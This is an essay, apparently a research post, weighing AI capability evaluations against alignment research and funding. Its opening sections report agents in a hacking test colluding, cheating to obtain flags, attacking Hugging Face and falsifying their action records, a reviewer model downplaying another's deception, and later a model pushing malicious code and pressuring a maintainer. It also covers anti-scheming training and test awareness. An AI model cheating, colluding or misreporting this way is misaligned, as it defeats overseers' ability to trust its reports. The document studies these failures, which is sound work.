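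In the hacking test ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to extract a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they discovered other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

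Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the stolen flags would have passed.

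Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had at first assumed the agents were after the answers. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents, and that they tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified actions, all apparently small trials.

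This gave alignment researchers a detailed example of agents pursuing a high score by means they recognised as outside their task, and evidence that agents will help each other without any benefit to themselves. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack took part in it, but at least one recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Finding out why the agents differed would be a good alignment project.

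The investigation also revealed a weakness in using AI to supervise AI, which should be useful to anyone planning to have AI systems check each other's alignment. The investigators had more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One reviewing agent failed to make clear that another agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to check, it suggested that the first had made the action sound too bad.

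But OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions, and none covered how the behaviour arose in training or how to fix it. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away, so they couldn't change the conditions and see whether the agents still cheated. Alignment researchers therefore received a well-documented failure without an explanation of its cause. Readers suggested that impossible tasks had pushed the agents towards cheating, but only someone with access to the models could test this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the investigation informed the company's own analysis, so the findings may have reached people with that access.

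The arrangement also partly supports Alfour's complaint about dependence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes the removal. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with companies and that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its judgement calls.

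Two commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* seem right. One said that no other industry would call the investigation independent, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI's terms. The other thought it had serious limits but was much better than having only the company's account.

It also took little of researchers' time. The investigators spent a total of at most 18 working days at OpenAI, less than a tenth of a researcher-year. Even if the preparation and writing took ten times as long, there are few alignment projects from which other researchers learn so much after less than a year's work. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited a group it had never worked with, so some of the time METR spent building that relationship should be counted too. And one of the three investigators, Greenblatt, came from Redwood, so part of the expertise came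 from alignment research.

### What a year of alignment research is worth

*What just happened?*, Ngo's 2026 essay on how alignment researchers advanced AI, makes the value of alignment research look less certain too. Besides WebGPT, it discusses Sparrow, a chatbot developed at DeepMind under Geoffrey Irving. DeepMind presented Sparrow as a way to improve alignment, but Ngo says it became important for the company's later commercial model, Gemini. Ngo also thinks that systems built to automate alignment research will speed up AI research in general. He no longer believes that any common definition of "alignment research" identifies work that is reliably good for the world.

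But Ngo is hopeful about using a deeper theory of intelligence to align neural networks, and he considers Anthropic's early interpretability work scientifically valuable. A year of work on either could easily be worth more than a year of capability testing.

### The beliefs behind the disagreement

For a rough comparison of evaluations with alignment research, suppose 100 evaluators work for three years and 300 people do alignment research. If the evaluators delay dangerous AI by a year, as Barnes hoped, alignment gets 300 extra researcher-years, or one for each evaluator-year of work. The value of an evaluator-year, measured in years of alignment research, then equals the chance that the evaluators cause the delay.

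The invented low and high cases had break-even ratios of 0.20 and 0.67, so evaluations would be worthwhile if that chance was at least 20% in the low case or 67% in the high case. But a year of alignment research with very capable models may be worth more than an ordinary year, as Barnes and Karnofsky think. If it is worth three times as much, the required chances fall to about 7% and 22%.

| Value of the extra year | Chance of a delay needed, low case | Chance needed, high case |
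|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary year | 20% | 67% |
| Three times an ordinary year | 7% | 22% |

Extra time should count only if evaluations caused it, not if a disaster would have made governments stop anyway. The calculation leaves out other benefits of evaluations, such as the Hugging Face findings, and any harm evaluations do by reassuring people or attracting investors.

How much people value each kind of work depends partly on how much time they think is left. In August 2026 Cotra thought that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Anyone who agrees will doubt that a new theory of alignment can be ready in time and will want better warnings now. But they should also doubt that a standard can become law that quickly, so the warnings would have to change what companies do within months. Someone who expects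 to have 15 years can give a theorist time to fail several times, and will put less value on a test that models may outgrow in two years.

Thinking that alignment is hard is not by itself a reason to prefer either alignment research or evaluations. If the methods companies already use are nearly good enough, neither one more alignment researcher nor an extra year gained through evaluations would prevent much harm. If alignment needs another 50 years, neither would make much difference, and evaluations would matter mainly if they helped persuade governments to stop AI development for a very long time. Both the researcher and the extra year are worth most when the problem is solvable but researchers might not finish in time.

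The value of evaluations depends much more than the value of alignment research on whether governments will act on test results. If they never will, the chance of a delay depends on the companies, and Anthropic's rewriting of its policy suggests that this chance is low. If governments would act on the general warnings Alfour wants to give them, they don't need evaluators to persuade them, though they may need some to enforce the rules. Evaluations are most valuable if politicians are willing to restrict dangerous models but want evidence about which ones are dangerous. Karnofsky sees some signs of this in SB 53 and the EU's code, while Habryka thinks future regulation is very unlikely to depend much on such tests.

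## Did evaluation work bring people, money or tools to alignment?

Evaluation work probably brought some people and money into alignment research, mainly because Britain's testing institute later set up an alignment team and a grant programme. Apollo's tests for deception also helped OpenAI train models to deceive less. But both gains came about two years after the institute and Apollo were founded, and tests of weapons knowledge had little to do with either.

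Evaluation work can increase the supply of people and money for alignment as well as draw from it. The opportunity-cost argument is simplest if that supply is fixed. If only 300 people can do alignment research, each one who joins an evaluation group leaves one fewer for alignment. But a government that would never have paid for alignment theory might pay for safety tests, hire people who understand AI risk to run them, and then take their advice about what else to fund. In the formula, this gain is *r*, the number of alignment-researcher-years that each evaluator-year brings in. It is 0.10 in both invented cases.

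Funding can grow much faster than the supply of experienced researchers. Resolution, the new organisation working on superintelligent AI, acknowledged at its launch that funders were already struggling to spend money because so few experienced researchers were available to found teams. The number of senior researchers may therefore be nearly fixed over a few years, even if funding grows.

### UK AISI's alignment team

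The alignment team doesn't seem to have been part of the original plan for UK AISI, which the government founded in November 2023 largely to test models. When Irving left DeepMind for the institute, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls that view "a bad take", because he had underestimated how much useful research people could do outside the AI companies.

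The AI Security Institute's alignment team grew out of work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Irving helped start a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, and the institute later split it into several teams. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the alignment team that April as new and said it would both do and fund research. The institute explained in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it had spent the previous year building evaluations and would now do and fund more research to reduce the risks.

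The two kinds of work are connected because capability tests can't show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so its safety case needs some other argument. The alignment team sketches the safety case that a proposed alignment method would support and looks for missing steps. According to the AI Security Institute's account of the plan, the team then tries to turn each missing step into a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund experts who don't yet work on alignment.

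Its main example is debate between AI systems. Debate works only if honesty is the winning strategy, but in some debates honesty can be intractably harder than deception. A second problem is that proofs from learning theory usually allow a small rate of failure. That might be acceptable if the failures were random, but an advanced model could choose when to fail. A complexity theorist could work on the first problem and a learning theorist on the second without either mastering the whole safety case. One commenter did not expect debate to work but thought the subproblems would be broadly useful anyway.

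This seems a sensible way to recruit established scientists, who tend to resist changing topics and to have less impact when they do. A learning theorist who gets a learning-theory problem has a smaller change to make. The team thought existing problems could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there were, which would be more than 100 people if there were about a dozen, as the September 2025 count suggests.

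### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's main grant programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026, after OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million. The programme had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The 60 winning projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

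Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and covered mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. The institute described three of the projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.
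- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They also study what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict, and hope to use it to steer models away from misaligned solutions.

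These projects differ in how much they add to alignment. LawZero already existed to build safe AI, so its grant may mostly have let it do more of that work. The economists are more likely to have entered the field because of the programme. Silverstein had already helped develop the Stanford algorithm, so that grant probably turned an existing line of research towards alignment.

The institute also runs a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which asks applicants for research that would not happen without its money, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The institute said it had judged Alignment Project proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A project could do well on all five even if another funder would have paid for it.

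### Would the money have reached alignment anyway?

Some of the money would probably have gone to alignment research anyway. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already funded their own alignment research. The institute did not say how much of the other £21.4 million came from governments.

Britain also funded related research without putting a testing institute in charge. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that ARIA, the government's high-risk research agency, had announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI the year before. The programme's teams include experts in category theory and formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. The White House had called for alignment funding a week before the £15 million project launched, so political interest did not depend entirely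 on UK AISI.

On the other hand, to fund alignment, a government needs people who can tell good proposals from bad ones, and UK AISI had already hired some. Its researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and can advise them throughout their projects. Without the institute, Britain would probably have funded some of this work, but later and with less expert help. Even the initial £15 million (about $20 million) was a lot for the field. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

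Most of the institute's own money still seems to go to work other than the Alignment Project. The government department responsible for the institute, DSIT, gave it a budget of £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year until 2030, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). Paying the project's entire £27 million over two years would have taken about a fifth of its budget, and the institute's partners paid part of that sum. DSIT's most senior official did not list the project among the institute's achievements for the year, which included testing more than 30 models, reaching agreements with AI companies and employing over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026).

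The programme may not last, either. The AI Security Institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute should not become a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff. The government set out about £600 million of AI security funding in October 2026, and the largest part went to biosecurity (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026).

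The institute has also lost several of its alignment researchers to Resolution, though its job board still lists an alignment team. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders say a key reason for joining forces was that they had worked together while some were at the institute and others at Timaeus. If they are right, the institute deserves some credit for Resolution. But Irving had led alignment teams before he went into government, so his return mostly makes up for what alignment lost when he left.

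Resolution's $160 million is philanthropic, and $52 million of it depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution expects to compete with other alignment groups for experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Only staff who would otherwise have worked outside alignment should count towards *r*.

### Apollo's tests and OpenAI's training

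Apollo's work with OpenAI is a better example of a test that directly helped alignment research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint attempt to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Since nobody can observe a secret goal directly, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found these actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

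OpenAI led most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments. Because punishing a model whenever it gets caught might only teach it to hide its deception better, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short list of principles and trained them to reason about these before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception. A model that can't comply with them must refuse and bring the problem to a person.

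Different researchers built the 26 evaluations separately, using different methods, to find out whether the lesson carried over to new situations. The evaluations included more than 180 environments. OpenAI also ran its own test, based on conversations like those ChatGPT has with real users.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
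| Deception in OpenAI's realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, though a few serious failures remained. Deception in the realistic conversations fell by only a little over half. OpenAI warned against comparing the two results directly because it had measured them differently. It also did not fully understand why deception fell less.

One possible reason is that the models recognized that they were being tested. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Removing statements about being tested increased covert actions, and adding such statements reduced them. Both this training and ordinary capability training had also made the models more likely to recognize a test. The thirtyfold improvement therefore probably overstates how much better the models would behave in real use.

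Apollo Research has since found another reason for caution. Its *Scheming research* summarises a July 2026 paper which found that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their commercial models makes those models seek reward more, even though visible misbehaviour is falling.

### When a test helps alignment researchers

The anti-scheming tests were useful because they measured the behaviour that the training was supposed to change. Researchers could run them before and after training, and read the models' reasoning to see why the results had changed. Most tests of weapons knowledge can't help in this way, because a model can know a lot or a little about pathogens however well aligned it is. If a model's biology score drops after training, the developer learns something about the risk of misuse but almost nothing about whether the model does what people intend.

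Some methods from capability testing may still carry over to alignment, such as ways of getting a model's best performance. UK AISI's alignment team expects people to need AI assistance to supervise other AI systems, and one way to avoid mistakes is to make sure the assistant performs as well as it can.

A capability test can also reveal an alignment problem by accident. During the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines why the model did this and how alignment failures contributed. The answers should interest alignment researchers, but the chance of such an accident is a weak reason to run more hacking tests.

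Tests designed around an alignment question are more likely to be useful to alignment researchers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. Anyone who plans to use AI agents for alignment research needs tests like this. The Alignment Project treats benchmark design as a research area, including tests of whether people can supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge.

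Critics can reply that alignment researchers would have built such tests themselves. OpenAI already had its own deception test and had been studying scheming for some time, so it might well have tried anti-scheming training without Apollo. But the result was more convincing because separate researchers built the tests, and Apollo already had people who specialised in catching deception.

Apollo's success is also a weak defence of dangerous capability evaluations, because its tests measured what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Training a model not to scheme is alignment research by any ordinary definition, so Apollo staff who worked on it were not lost to alignment while they did so. It would be inconsistent to count their work as a gain in *r* and also count them as displaced researchers. Help to other teams does belong in *r*. For example, if Apollo's tests made a ten-person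 alignment team at OpenAI 20% more productive for a year, that would add two researcher-years.

### Inspect

There is less evidence that shared software helped alignment research. Inspect is UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They also say that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted UK AISI's in-house evaluation tools. Some of those non-profits may do alignment research, but most of the known benefit has gone to other evaluators.

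Inspect could plausibly help alignment researchers too, since they also run models on large sets of tasks and score the results. If it saved 100 of them two weeks a year each, alignment would gain about four researcher-years annually. But compared with the software they would otherwise have used, Inspect could easily save them days rather than weeks. Burns and colleagues did their interpretability experiments in 2022, before Inspect existed, and AI agents can now write much of the code for a new experiment.

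### What this means for the formula

Of these gains, only UK AISI's grants are large enough to change *r* much. If each year of a researcher's work costs £150,000, including computing and overheads, the £27 million pays for 180 researcher-years. How much of this counts as a gain from the institute's evaluation work depends on what would have happened without that work and on how productive the newcomers are. The table gives two guesses. Both assume that UK AISI had used 150 evaluator-years by the time it announced the grants, and that all the other evaluation groups together had used another 150 but brought nobody into alignment.

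| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that would not have happened otherwise | 20% | 60% |
| Newcomers' output, relative to an average alignment researcher | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average researcher-years gained | 18 | 86 |
| *r* for UK AISI alone | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| *r* for all evaluation groups | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The earlier figure of 0.10 is within the range for all the groups, but near the bottom. With the optimistic value of 0.29, the break-even ratio in the low case falls from 0.20 to about 0.01, so evaluations would be worthwhile even if they did very little good. In the high case, it falls only from 0.67 to 0.48. So if most evaluators would have been good alignment researchers, the grants make up for less than half of the loss, even at the optimistic value.

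An average is also a poor guide to what the next evaluator would contribute. The grants happened because a government had an institute with money, access to ministers and a few senior people who cared about alignment. They are a good argument for having founded UK AISI, but not for hiring its hundredth tester or another engineer at METR, since either would probably bring almost nobody into alignment.

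The gain also came late. UK AISI awarded the first grants 27 months after its founding, and the new researchers then needed time to produce results. Someone who expected dangerous AI by 2027 should therefore have given this gain very little weight in 2023.
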